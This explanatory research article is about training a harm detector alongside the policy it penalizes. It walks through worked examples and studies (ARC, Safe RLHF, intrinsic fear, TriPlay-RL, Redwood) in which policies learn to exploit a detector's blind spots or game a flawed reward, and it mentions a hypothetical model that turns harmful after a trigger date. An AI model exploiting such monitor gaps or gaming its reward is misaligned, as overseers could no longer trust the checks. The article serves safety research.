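# Training a harm detector alongside the policy it penalizes

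## Why a policy learns to get past a fixed harm detector

Developers often train an AI system, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, a scoring process gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Rewarding useful work does not by itself prevent the rare output that would do grave damage, so a developer may add a harm detector, a learned classifier that scores how likely an output is to be catastrophic. Training then subtracts a penalty proportional to this score from the reward, and the policy moves away from outputs that the detector scores high.

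A learned detector, however, mistakenly gives some kinds of harmful output a low score, so the policy isn't penalized for producing them. A frozen detector, one that nobody updates while the policy trains against it, keeps making the same mistakes, and training can push the policy toward the harmful outputs it misses. One proposed remedy is co-training, in which the developer keeps updating the detector on the policy's own outputs during the policy's training.

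### An engineering assistant and its detector

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a scenario that fits this problem well. A powerful engineering assistant M receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Project descriptions come from a distribution D, which sets how likely each one is. The assistant should do useful work and never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

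The harm detector C reads the suggested action and returns 1 for "catastrophic" or 0 for "not catastrophic". The quantity of interest is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x from D,

the probability that the detector flags the assistant's answer to a random project. This is a probability of flags. It equals the probability of harm only if the detector makes no errors.

ARC's default way to build C is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's suggestions. ARC gives the weaker system more time to think and lets it question M about parts of its plan, run separate experiments to check M's claims, and flag whatever it does not understand. These steps are slow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that running C might take much longer than running M, which would rule out checking every output after deployment. In some high-stakes settings, blocking an output could itself be catastrophic,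 because no safe fallback exists. So the developer uses C during training and relies on M afterwards.

ARC assumes for this scenario that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that an assistant can be useful while almost never triggering C. It says it does not know how to build such a detector, since a real one might miss harm from a stronger system or flag harmless actions.

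### The penalized objective and the detector's errors

Write R(x, M(x)) for the ordinary reward, which measures how useful the action is. Training with a penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

J(M) = E[R(x, M(x))] − λ · E[C(M(x))],

where E is the average over project descriptions from D, and λ (lambda) sets how much a flag costs. If C returns only 0 or 1, then E[C(M(x))] is the flag probability above. C can also return a score between 0 and 1, in which case the penalty grows with the score.

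The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every output that scores above it. The false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that the detector passes (false negatives), and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags (false positives). If the detector is otherwise unchanged, lowering the threshold can only reduce false negatives and add false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

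Both rates depend on which outputs the developer measures them on. Suppose a detector passes 1% of the harmful outputs in a test set. If the policy later produces a different mix of harmful outputs, the detector could pass any fraction of them, even though it hasn't changed.

### One blind spot in a hundred

The following numbers are invented for illustration. There are 100 kinds of harmful output, and the detector always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. It never flags a harmless output. A harmless output earns a reward of 1.0. A harmful output earns 1.5, perhaps because a plan that skips an expensive safeguard appears cheaper and faster, and so scores higher on usefulness. A flag subtracts 10 from the reward.

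A harmful output of a kind that the detector catches therefore earns 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, an ordinary output earns 1.0, and a harmful output of the missed kind earns 1.5. The best policy under this objective thus produces only the missed kind. If the policy's harmful outputs were spread evenly over the 100 kinds at the start, the detector's miss rate on them rises from 1% to 100%, while it still catches 99% of the harmful outputs in the original test set.

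Raising the penalty weight λ does not help here, because the detector gives the missed kind of harmful output a score of zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. A larger λ could help only if the detector scored that kind at least slightly above ordinary outputs.

Real training rarely runs all the way to the best policy. Developers often limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, by charging it β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution has a known form, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives in another context: each output's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(reward/β). A small β means a loose limit and strong optimization. Suppose that 1% of the policy's outputs are harmful at the start, spread evenly over the 100 kinds. The formula then gives these results:

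| Stage | Harmful share of all outputs | Flagged share of all outputs | Miss rate among harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 0.017% | under 0.0001% | 99.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.5% | about 0 | about 100% |
| β = 0.05 | 69% | about 0 | about 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Light training against the frozen detector makes this policy about sixty times safer, because the 99 visible kinds of harm nearly vanish. Harder training then makes it far more harmful than it was at the start. The flagged share stays near zero from the second row on, so a developer who watches only the flags cannot tell the safest row from the worst one. The miss rate is already nearly 100% when the policy is at its safest, so the detector catches almost none of the harmful outputs that remain.

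The same pattern appears with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to stand in for human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained against such models with increasing optimization pressure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that the reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. Gao et al. measured true performance with a second, fixed reward model in place of human labels, so the result may not fully carry over to deployed systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the effect to strong optimization moving the policy toward outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

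A policy can learn to exploit a flawed reward through an output that is rare at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which start with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the starting distribution, the reward correlates positively with acceptability and looks like a sensible guide. But optimization favors the 2% output, which has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability.

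In the example, the policy learns the missed kind of harm only because it earns more reward than ordinary work. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states more generally that maximizing a flawed reward can go wrong when a bad output scores above the truly best one. The paper also finds a milder danger, which is that a bad output scoring below the best one but above the policy's current average can stall training around that output. The policy in the example starts with an average reward of about 0.91, so a missed kind of harm that earned 0.95 could slow training without ever becoming the highest-scoring choice.

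*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small controlled case in which a language model that answered legal questions was trained against a fixed scorer of surface features. Its answers became longer and persistently noncommittal, with more citations and jargon. The score rose without a matching gain in correctness, and training also made the diagnostic score meant to expose the problem ineffective. Neither this scorer nor the reward models above are harm detectors, but the argument still applies because it requires only a fixed scorer with errors and a policy that training rewards for exploiting them.

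### Penalizing an estimated probability

Another weakness of penalizing flagged outputs is that the policy learns nothing about harm that never occurs in training. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a developer draws n samples and the harmful event has a probability far below 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero. The developer then can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A system that runs many more times in deployment than in training may still produce the event.

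Tail-risk estimation is an attempt to get the number another way, for instance from the model's internal workings. ARC gives a simple case in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that C flags an output only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The flag probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by direct sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may never write documents convincing enough to trigger the harmful behavior. But an estimator might find three neurons that each check one clue, and work out that harm follows if all three fire together.

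The methods are at an early stage. ARC tested several on language models of one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was the model outputting a particular token (a word or piece of a word) with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the event beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. For the same task, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It also proposes a way to score the estimates, since underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste auditing effort.

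A developer can train the policy to lower such an estimate, p, as well as read it. Each training step changes the policy slightly in the direction that lowers log p. Using the logarithm keeps the training signal strong when harm is rare, because a fall from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³ counts as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. ARC's plans center on estimating the probability of catastrophe this way and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

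This does not remove the pressure on the detector. The estimate concerns C(M(x)), and ARC's method treats C and M as one larger network. Leave false positives aside, and write h for the probability that the policy's output is harmful and d for the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags. Then p = h × d, and

log p = log h + log d.

A tenfold cut in harm lowers this objective exactly as much as a tenfold cut in detection, and training will follow whichever is easier. This can happen without anyone sampling a harmful output, because the estimate already depends on how the policy's internal features feed into the detector's. Suppose one of the three conditions is incidental to the harm, such as the presence of a technical term that dangerous plans tend to contain. Training could make that term a thousand times rarer in the policy's plans. The estimate would fall a thousandfold, but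 every dangerous plan could remain in different wording. ARC lists the imperfect detector as a separate problem from computing the estimate, and even a perfect estimator would not solve it.

### Two things called adversarial training

In ARC's scheme, "adversarial training" means a search for difficult inputs. One process adjusts D to find project descriptions on which the detector flags the policy, M, more often, while another adjusts M so that the detector flags it less often. Because the detector stays fixed, harder project descriptions don't remove any blind spot it has, and they may give the policy more chances to exploit it.

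The same name also covers adversarial training of the detector, in which the developer looks for outputs that the detector misjudges, obtains their true labels, and trains the detector on them. Co-training does this while the policy is still learning, using the policy's own outputs to find the errors. It needs an oracle, a slow but trusted source of true labels, such as people, a stronger checking process or the environment itself. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, raises the underlying difficulty of training a system on its failures when no computer program can determine what counts as a failure.

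In the example with 100 kinds of harm, one successful update would make ordinary work the best choice again, because flagging the missed kind lowers its payoff from 1.5 to −8.5. But real harm does not come in a known number of kinds, and the update might have side effects. If the new detector also flagged a tenth of ordinary outputs at random, the average payoff for ordinary work would fall from 1.0 to zero. If it stopped catching one of the other 99 kinds, the best policy would switch to that kind.

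The success of co-training therefore depends on whether the detector can keep up as training moves the policy into new blind spots, how the false alarm rate changes as the detector learns from more harmful examples, and whether joint training stays stable or keeps reopening gaps that earlier updates had closed.

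## How the detector and the policy are updated together

Co-training systems differ in the details, but one round usually has six steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Choose which of them to send to the oracle.
3. Obtain the oracle's labels, harmful or harmless, and add the labeled outputs to a store of earlier ones.
4. Retrain the detector on a mix of old and new examples.
5. Reset the threshold for the new detector.
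6. Resume training the policy, with the new detector supplying the penalty.

### Choosing which outputs to label

New labels can correct the detector's errors only on the kinds of output that someone sampled. Ordinary outputs show how the policy usually behaves, but if harm is rare, nearly all of them are harmless. Sampling with more randomness, or using inputs written to provoke harm, will produce more harmful examples, but the detector's error rates on those samples may differ from its error rates in normal use.

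Because the oracle is slow, the developer can label only a small part of the sample. Suppose the detector estimates the probability that each output is safe, and the developer accepts any output that scores at least 99%. Labeling an output below 99% can't reveal a false negative, since the detector already flags it. Among accepted outputs, those just above the threshold are the most likely to be false negatives. If the scores are calibrated, an output scored 99.1% has a 0.9% chance of being harmful and one scored 99.9% has a 0.1% chance, so the developer would expect to find nine times as many errors by labeling outputs at 99.1% as by labeling the same number at 99.9%.

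One objection to the near-threshold rule is that the score measures the detector's uncertainty about whether an output is harmful, so a label carries the most information at 50%, where the detector is least certain. What the detector learns there may also carry over to outputs that it now accepts. Defenders of the rule reply that the goal is fewer errors at the threshold. Lowering a harmful output's score from 50% to zero changes no decision because the output is already flagged, but lowering a score from 99.1% to 98.9% turns a pass into a flag. Which rule works better depends on how far each label generalizes, and that can't be determined by arithmetic. Labels near 50% also help find harmless outputs that the detector wrongly flags.

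Co-training complicates the near-threshold rule because the nine-to-one advantage assumes calibrated scores. Training pushes the policy toward outputs that the detector scores as safe, so the harmful outputs that remain may have very low harm scores. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of harm, the missed kind had a harm score of zero, so a developer who labeled only borderline outputs would never find it. Developers should therefore also label a random sample of the outputs with very low scores, even though most of those labels will find no missed harm.

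If a second detector catches some of the errors the first one misses, the developer could label the outputs on which the two disagree. However, combining the detectors could provide much of the same benefit without any labels. Searching for disagreements is still useful when running both detectors all the time would be too slow.

### Labels, old examples and the threshold

Retraining copies the oracle's mistakes into the detector. If labelers keep marking one kind of harmful output as harmless, the detector learns to miss it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, hired people to label language-model answers, keeping the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. Even so, annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

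A language model can label much faster than people can. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes OAIF, a method that uses a language model to judge fresh policy outputs during training. The survey also covers URPO, in which one model both produces the outputs and judges them. The model's own judgments alone often failed to produce a reliable judge, and the survey concludes that external human preference data remains necessary.

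The developer then has to decide how much of the old data to keep. Training only on the newest examples fits the detector to the policy's current behavior, but the detector may get worse at detecting kinds of harm that the policy has stopped producing. To prevent this, developers usually keep earlier examples in a replay buffer and mix some into each update.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how this choice affects reward models over four rounds. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stood in for human labelers, judging answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Pooling the data from all rounds gave the best true scores, beating both using only the latest data and drawing a fixed-size sample from every round, but training the reward model on the pooled data takes more compute each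 round.

An alternative to pooling the data is to keep the old models. Wolf and colleagues tried using the average score from all reward models so far, and also the lowest. With small reward models, neither method matched pooling the data, but with larger ones both came close by the fourth round. For harm detectors, the equivalent of taking the lowest reward would be to use the highest harm score that any detector so far gives an output. This would still catch everything that earlier detectors caught, but it would also keep all their false alarms.

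Retraining the detector may change the score it gives the same output, so the old threshold can produce different error rates. The developer can use newly labeled outputs to set a new threshold that meets either the false positive rate users will tolerate or the false negative rate needed for safety. The threshold also affects what the policy learns. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent with a learned penalty for approaching fatal situations. Changing the score at which the penalty took effect produced a range of avoidant behaviors, which they compare to anxiety disorders.

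### Resuming policy training

If a round lasts too long, the policy will exploit the detector's blind spots before the detector's next update. Shorter rounds limit this, but they require fresh labels more often.

Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had exploited a reward model, and their average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better than continuing, but it didn't fix the worst cases. However, restarting discards anything useful the policy learned in earlier rounds.

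Repeated rounds beat a single round however the data were combined. When training moved the first-round policy far from its starting point, its true score fell below zero, while the scores of policies from later rounds stayed positive. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after four. These reward models measured general quality rather than harm, and the simulated labeler was more consistent than human judges of harm are.

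### Intrinsic fear: a detector trained at every step

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained the detector and the policy together in simple games. Their policy was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from a buffer of past experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, they become rare in the buffer, the network forgets them, and the agent starts running into them again. A large negative reward for each catastrophe doesn't help once the examples are gone from the buffer.

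Lipton and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the fear model F, alongside the first. F estimates the probability that a state of the game will lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves, called the fear radius. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within the fear radius into a "danger" buffer and the earlier states into a "safe" buffer. With a fear radius of 5 and a catastrophe on turn 100, the last 5 states count as dangerous and the first 95 as safe.

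After every turn the algorithm updates both networks. It trains F on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. It then uses F to lower the value that the Q-network learns for an action:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The penalty starts near zero and grows steadily until it reaches full strength at a chosen step, because the authors found that large penalties trained more stably this way.

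The half-and-half batches ensure that F keeps training on dangerous states however rare they become, but they also inflate its output. If 1% of all states are dangerous, a state that is equally typical of both buffers gets a fear score of 50%, although its real chance of being dangerous is 1%. This does little harm when λ can compensate for the difference in scale, but it would mislead anyone who read the score as a probability.

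The authors compared agents that had a fear model with otherwise identical DQNs:

| Game | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with the fear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off a hill | 5 | Every agent stopped dying within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Far better than the plain DQN |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
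| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | Rapid learning, where the plain DQN earned zero reward |

Adventure Seeker, a game designed to expose the problem, gives the player more reward for standing higher on a hill that ends in a drop. The plain DQN soon learned to stay away from the drop, but after further training it always walked toward the edge. In this game, the fear agents used a fear factor of 40, which reached full strength after 1,000 steps. The experiments on the Atari games (Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway) used a factor of only 0.5, and the paper reports their outcomes as learning curves.

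In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the fear radius mattered a lot. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often produced scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which signaled milder danger while the agent could still respond. Replaying catastrophes more often to the Q-network, without any fear model, did not improve on the plain DQN.

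In Seaquest, the agent earned more points without dying less often. Lipton and colleagues suggest it may have found a strategy that trades lives for points. A working detector and a real penalty can thus improve the score without reducing the rate of harm.

These games were easy in one important way, because the environment labels every catastrophe. When the player loses a life, the game registers it immediately. The agent can't cause a catastrophe that the oracle labels as safe, so every fear model error that ends in a catastrophe yields a correct training example. An engineering assistant's dangerous plan has no such label, and a developer can't let the assistant carry it out to see what happens. Sanchez and colleagues remove part of this difficulty by training their penalty on a few example sequences, so the agent doesn't have to die to learn what to avoid, but someone still has to supply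 the examples.

An appendix to the intrinsic-fear paper describes a delay that affects any version of the loop. The new fear model learns from states that the previous policy visited, but its errors matter on the states that the next policy will visit. The paper's bound on the harm done by fear-model errors therefore has an extra term that grows with the difference between the states the two policies visit. The paper predicts that this difference will shrink as the updates get smaller. That is reasonable if the policy is settling down, but the term would stay large if the policy moved to a new blind spot in the fear model after every fix.

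### Safe RLHF: retraining between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model built from people's preferences. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate "cost model", which serves as the harm detector, to score harm. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and financial crime. They also ranked answers to the same question by harmfulness. The cost model learned from both kinds of label, so its score ranks answers by harm and is positive for those it classifies as unsafe.

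The policy then solves a constrained problem:

maximize E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ b,

where R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost score and b is a limit that the developer sets. In practice, training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and keeps adjusting λ. If α is a small step size, the update is

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (E[C] − b).

λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the average is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

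The limit applies to the average cost, so it protects only weakly against rare catastrophes. Suppose b is −3, 99% of answers have a cost of −4, and the other 1% are dangerous, with a cost of +10. The average is −3.86, so the policy meets the limit and λ falls. Dai and colleagues began with a constraint on every answer and replaced it with one on the average because the stricter version was hard to enforce by reinforcement learning.

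They ran three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that readily gave harmful answers. In each round they collected several answers per question from the latest model, sent them to the annotators, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest policy and added questions that exposed new weaknesses. For example, the first-round policy refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed suitable ones. The limit b was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so the later policies had to meet a stricter standard.

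On the evaluation questions, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe answers was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The later answers may have been harder to judge, since the policy had become safer and the researchers were looking for difficult questions, but we can't tell from these figures whether the cost model was instead getting worse.

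The experiment also doesn't show how much the retraining contributed, because each round brought new questions, a longer period of policy training and, after the first, a stricter limit. The paper's comparisons vary the penalty weight, the labeling scheme and the design of the cost model, but not whether it is retrained. Measuring the effect of retraining would also require a policy trained through all three rounds with the first cost model frozen.

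### Later language-model systems

Most successors to Safe RLHF have changed the constraint or the way training enforces it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take in more than text, and keeps the alternating updates of the policy and λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other methods, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method does not change the language model's weights, and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation. All these methods change how the harm score is used, so they would not correct a score that misses some kinds of harm.

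Some recent systems are described as co-evolving but train only an attacker and a defender, not the harm detector. *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker, which writes provocative prompts, together with a defender, which answers them. Its harm score comes from Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, and *DACE* (2026) uses the same classifier as its judge during training. A stronger attacker can reveal more of the defender's weaknesses, but only those the classifier recognizes.

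*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the detector alongside the policy. It updates an attacker, a defender (the policy) and an evaluator (the detector) in turn. The evaluator sorts each answer into one of three classes, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. The evaluator trains on prompts and answers from the other two roles, which several other AI models label by vote. This makes labels easy to obtain, but any harm that most of the voters miss will enter the evaluator's training data as safe.

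After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the largest defender, which has 14 billion parameters, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. Evaluator accuracy rose at every size:

| Evaluator size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% |

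This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the evaluator kept pace with the defenders. The 3,000 test answers came from one model, Qwen3-8B, without the study's training, and Tan and colleagues kept only those on which two labeling methods agreed. The test therefore left out many ambiguous cases, as well as the answers the trained defenders were giving by the end. As with Safe RLHF, the study's ablations (versions with one component removed) don't include a frozen evaluator. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in the evaluator may grow over repeated rounds, and they call for outside validation in high-stakes uses.

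### A toy race between fixes and new blind spots

How many rounds a developer needs depends on how many new blind spots each fix creates. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A detector starts with 40 blind spots, and each round of retraining closes up to 8 of them and opens 2 new ones. The total falls by 6 per round, so 4 are left after six rounds. The seventh round closes those 4, but it opens 2 more, and the total then stays at 2 unless a later fix opens none. The outlook gets much worse as the number of new openings approaches 8:

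| New blind spots per round | Rounds until the total stops falling | Blind spots left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | 33 | 7 |
| 8 | It never falls | 40 |

The steady rate of 8 closures is generous, because blind spots probably become harder to find as they become fewer. Suppose instead that each round closes a fifth of the remaining blind spots and opens 2. The first round still closes 8 and opens 2, but about 16 blind spots are left after seven rounds and the total levels off at 10, so a developer who extrapolated from the first round would be far too optimistic.

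The count also gives every blind spot equal weight, although a strongly optimized policy exploits some more than others. In the example with 100 kinds of harm, missing a single kind was enough for that harm to dominate the policy's behavior. Going from 40 blind spots to 2 makes the policy much safer only if the remaining two are hard to reach or earn little reward.

### When the penalty is a tail-risk estimate

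The systems above penalize outputs that the policy produced. ARC instead proposes penalizing the estimated probability that the detector will raise a flag. Retraining the detector changes when it raises a flag, so the developer's earlier estimates no longer hold.

As before, h is the probability of a harmful output and d is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags. With a false positive rate of f, the probability of a flag is

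p = h · d + (1 − h) · f.

Suppose that one in a billion of the policy's outputs is harmful, and that the detector catches 10% of harmful outputs and never flags harmless ones. It then flags 10⁻¹⁰ of all outputs. If retraining the detector raises its catch rate to 90%, the flagged fraction becomes 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the policy appears nine times more dangerous although it hasn't changed. If retraining also introduces one false alarm per million harmless outputs, the flagged fraction rises to about 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from false alarms. Training the policy to lower this fraction would mostly teach it to avoid harmless outputs that the detector wrongly flags.

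To tell whether the policy has improved, the developer has to compare the old and new policies under the same detector. Write p(M, C) for the estimate with policy M and detector C. The total change over one round splits into two parts:

log p(M₁, C₁) − log p(M₀, C₀) = [log p(M₁, C₁) − log p(M₀, C₁)] + [log p(M₀, C₁) − log p(M₀, C₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new policy and the second is the effect of the new detector. Computing both takes another estimate each round, for the old policy under the new detector. An estimator that reads the detector's internal features may also have to redo its analysis from scratch, because those features may work differently after retraining.

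Co-training also needs actual outputs to send to the oracle, whereas tail-risk estimation is meant for events that no sample contains. An estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁰ comes with no output for the oracle to label, so the developer would need a way to construct examples of these rare outputs.

None of the experiments in this section combines retraining the detector with training the policy against an estimated tail probability. Lipton, Dai, Tan and their colleagues retrained a detector on outputs or states that had occurred in training, but they did not train the policy against such an estimate. ARC's experiments on rare tokens had no learned detector to retrain.

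## The case that the detector can keep pace

### A reward function that looks for its own errors

Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed an early version of co-training in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that a trained system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is usually "a static object" that can't respond to being exploited. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could explore the environment and become harder to fool.

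"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes or cover a mess with something opaque. A fixed reward function that reads only the robot's camera would reward it either way. The proposed reward agent would look for situations that the robot rates as high-reward but a person would rate as low-reward. For instance, it might lift the rug in a room the robot reported as clean and ask a person to judge the floor. Each disagreement gives the reward agent a new training example. A harm detector built this way would search for high-reward outputs that the oracle considers harmful, rather than wait for them to appear in a sample.

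Amodei and colleagues compare this arrangement to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network produces fake samples, such as images of faces, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. As each network improves, the other's task gets harder. But a GAN's training program can label every sample automatically by whether it came from the generator, whereas the developer of a harm detector needs an oracle to find out which outputs are harmful. Ideal GAN training also ends with a discriminator that can only guess which samples are real, while a harm detector is useful only if it can still recognize harmful outputs.

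"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense", but doesn't explain that sense. One reading is that the detector has to be better only at judging outputs and can be worse at everything else. ARC's proposed detector fits this reading, since it is a weaker system that gets more time and can question the policy.

The policy is also more constrained than a researcher attacking an image classifier. The researcher can feed the classifier any pattern of pixels, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent has to bring about the misleading observations in its environment. A language model is less constrained because it can write any text, although the text must still earn reward for usefulness. According to the paper, improving the reward model can in principle fix such exploits,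 but whether this works in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about reward modeling.

Amodei and colleagues offered their proposal as a preliminary idea. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that they did not implement it.

### The equal-knowledge argument

Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, made an argument in 2022 that doesn't require a more powerful detector. They were training a classifier to detect when a story's next sentence injured a character, a project that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe. They considered training a policy to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and reasoned that this shouldn't work:

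1. If the policy and the detector start from the same pretrained model, they know roughly the same things.
2. Suppose that training teaches the policy to produce some set of harmful outputs reliably.
3. Given equivalent training data, the detector could have learned that all of those outputs are harmful.
4. A detector that had learned this would flag them, so none of them would get past it.

For co-training, the argument implies that when a policy gets past the detector, the detector could have caught the harm with more training data, which the oracle can supply.

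Redwood's researchers later added a note saying that the questions were subtler than they had thought and that they no longer completely stood by their claims. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the argument overlooked a source of new data for the detector, because training an attacking policy leads people to label outputs on which the detector fails. Ziegler agreed that the argument was "a little bit overstated" and that an attacking policy could be a good way to choose what to label. He still defended the narrower claim that if both models start with roughly the same knowledge and nobody adds much new data, training shouldn't produce a policy that reliably fools the original detector.

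Filan's objection undermines the case against building an attacker and helps the case for co-training. If an attacker finds errors, people can label them and the detector can learn from the labels. An error that remained after the detector had trained on plenty of correctly labeled examples would be a more serious problem. Filan and Ziegler discussed one way this could happen. The network might contain the relevant knowledge in a form that ordinary training, which improves the network in small steps, can't use.

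Step 3 also assumes that a model able to produce a kind of harm can learn to recognize it, which isn't always true. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if they are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Similarly, it might be far easier for a policy to insert a flaw into a design than for the detector to find it. A defender of the argument could reply that the detector should also be given the policy's written reasoning or internal activity, where the flaw may be easier to spot.

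The argument is strongest for harm that takes skill. Ziegler told AXRP that he expects incompetence to cause fewer failures as systems improve, and that he worries more about catastrophes that require a specific, coherent set of actions. A policy needs a lot of knowledge to carry out such actions, and a detector with the same knowledge is more likely to recognize them.

### The concentration argument

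The more often a policy exploits a blind spot in the detector, the more examples of the missed harm the oracle can label, and these labeled examples are the data needed to repair the blind spot. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. They mean this as a warning, but the agent's persistence also gives the developer time to collect examples.

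Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 kinds of harm and one blind spot, the developer sends 1,000 randomly chosen outputs to the oracle at each level of optimization:

| Stage | Missed kind's share of outputs | Expected examples in 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| β = 1 | 0.017% | 0.17 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 15 |
| β = 0.05 | 69% | 690 |

Before training, the developer would probably find no examples of harm, but there would also be little to find. At β = 0.1, the developer would almost certainly discover the problem from the sample. This works only if the developer labels outputs that the detector has passed.

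How much each repair achieves depends on how well the detector generalizes. If it learns to recognize the whole kind of harm from 15 labeled examples, the policy has to find another way to earn reward. If it learns only a few phrases, the policy can reword the same plans to avoid the penalty.

### A formal version

Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and first proposed Redwood's project, gives a more formal version of this reasoning in *low stakes alignment*. He considers a system that makes a long series of decisions while its developers keep retraining it on new data. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it eventually adapts. If no small group of decisions matters much, the bad decisions it makes while adapting do little total harm.

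Let T be the number of decisions, ρ (rho) the most that one decision can cost, and k the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many decisions cuts the average to a tenth.

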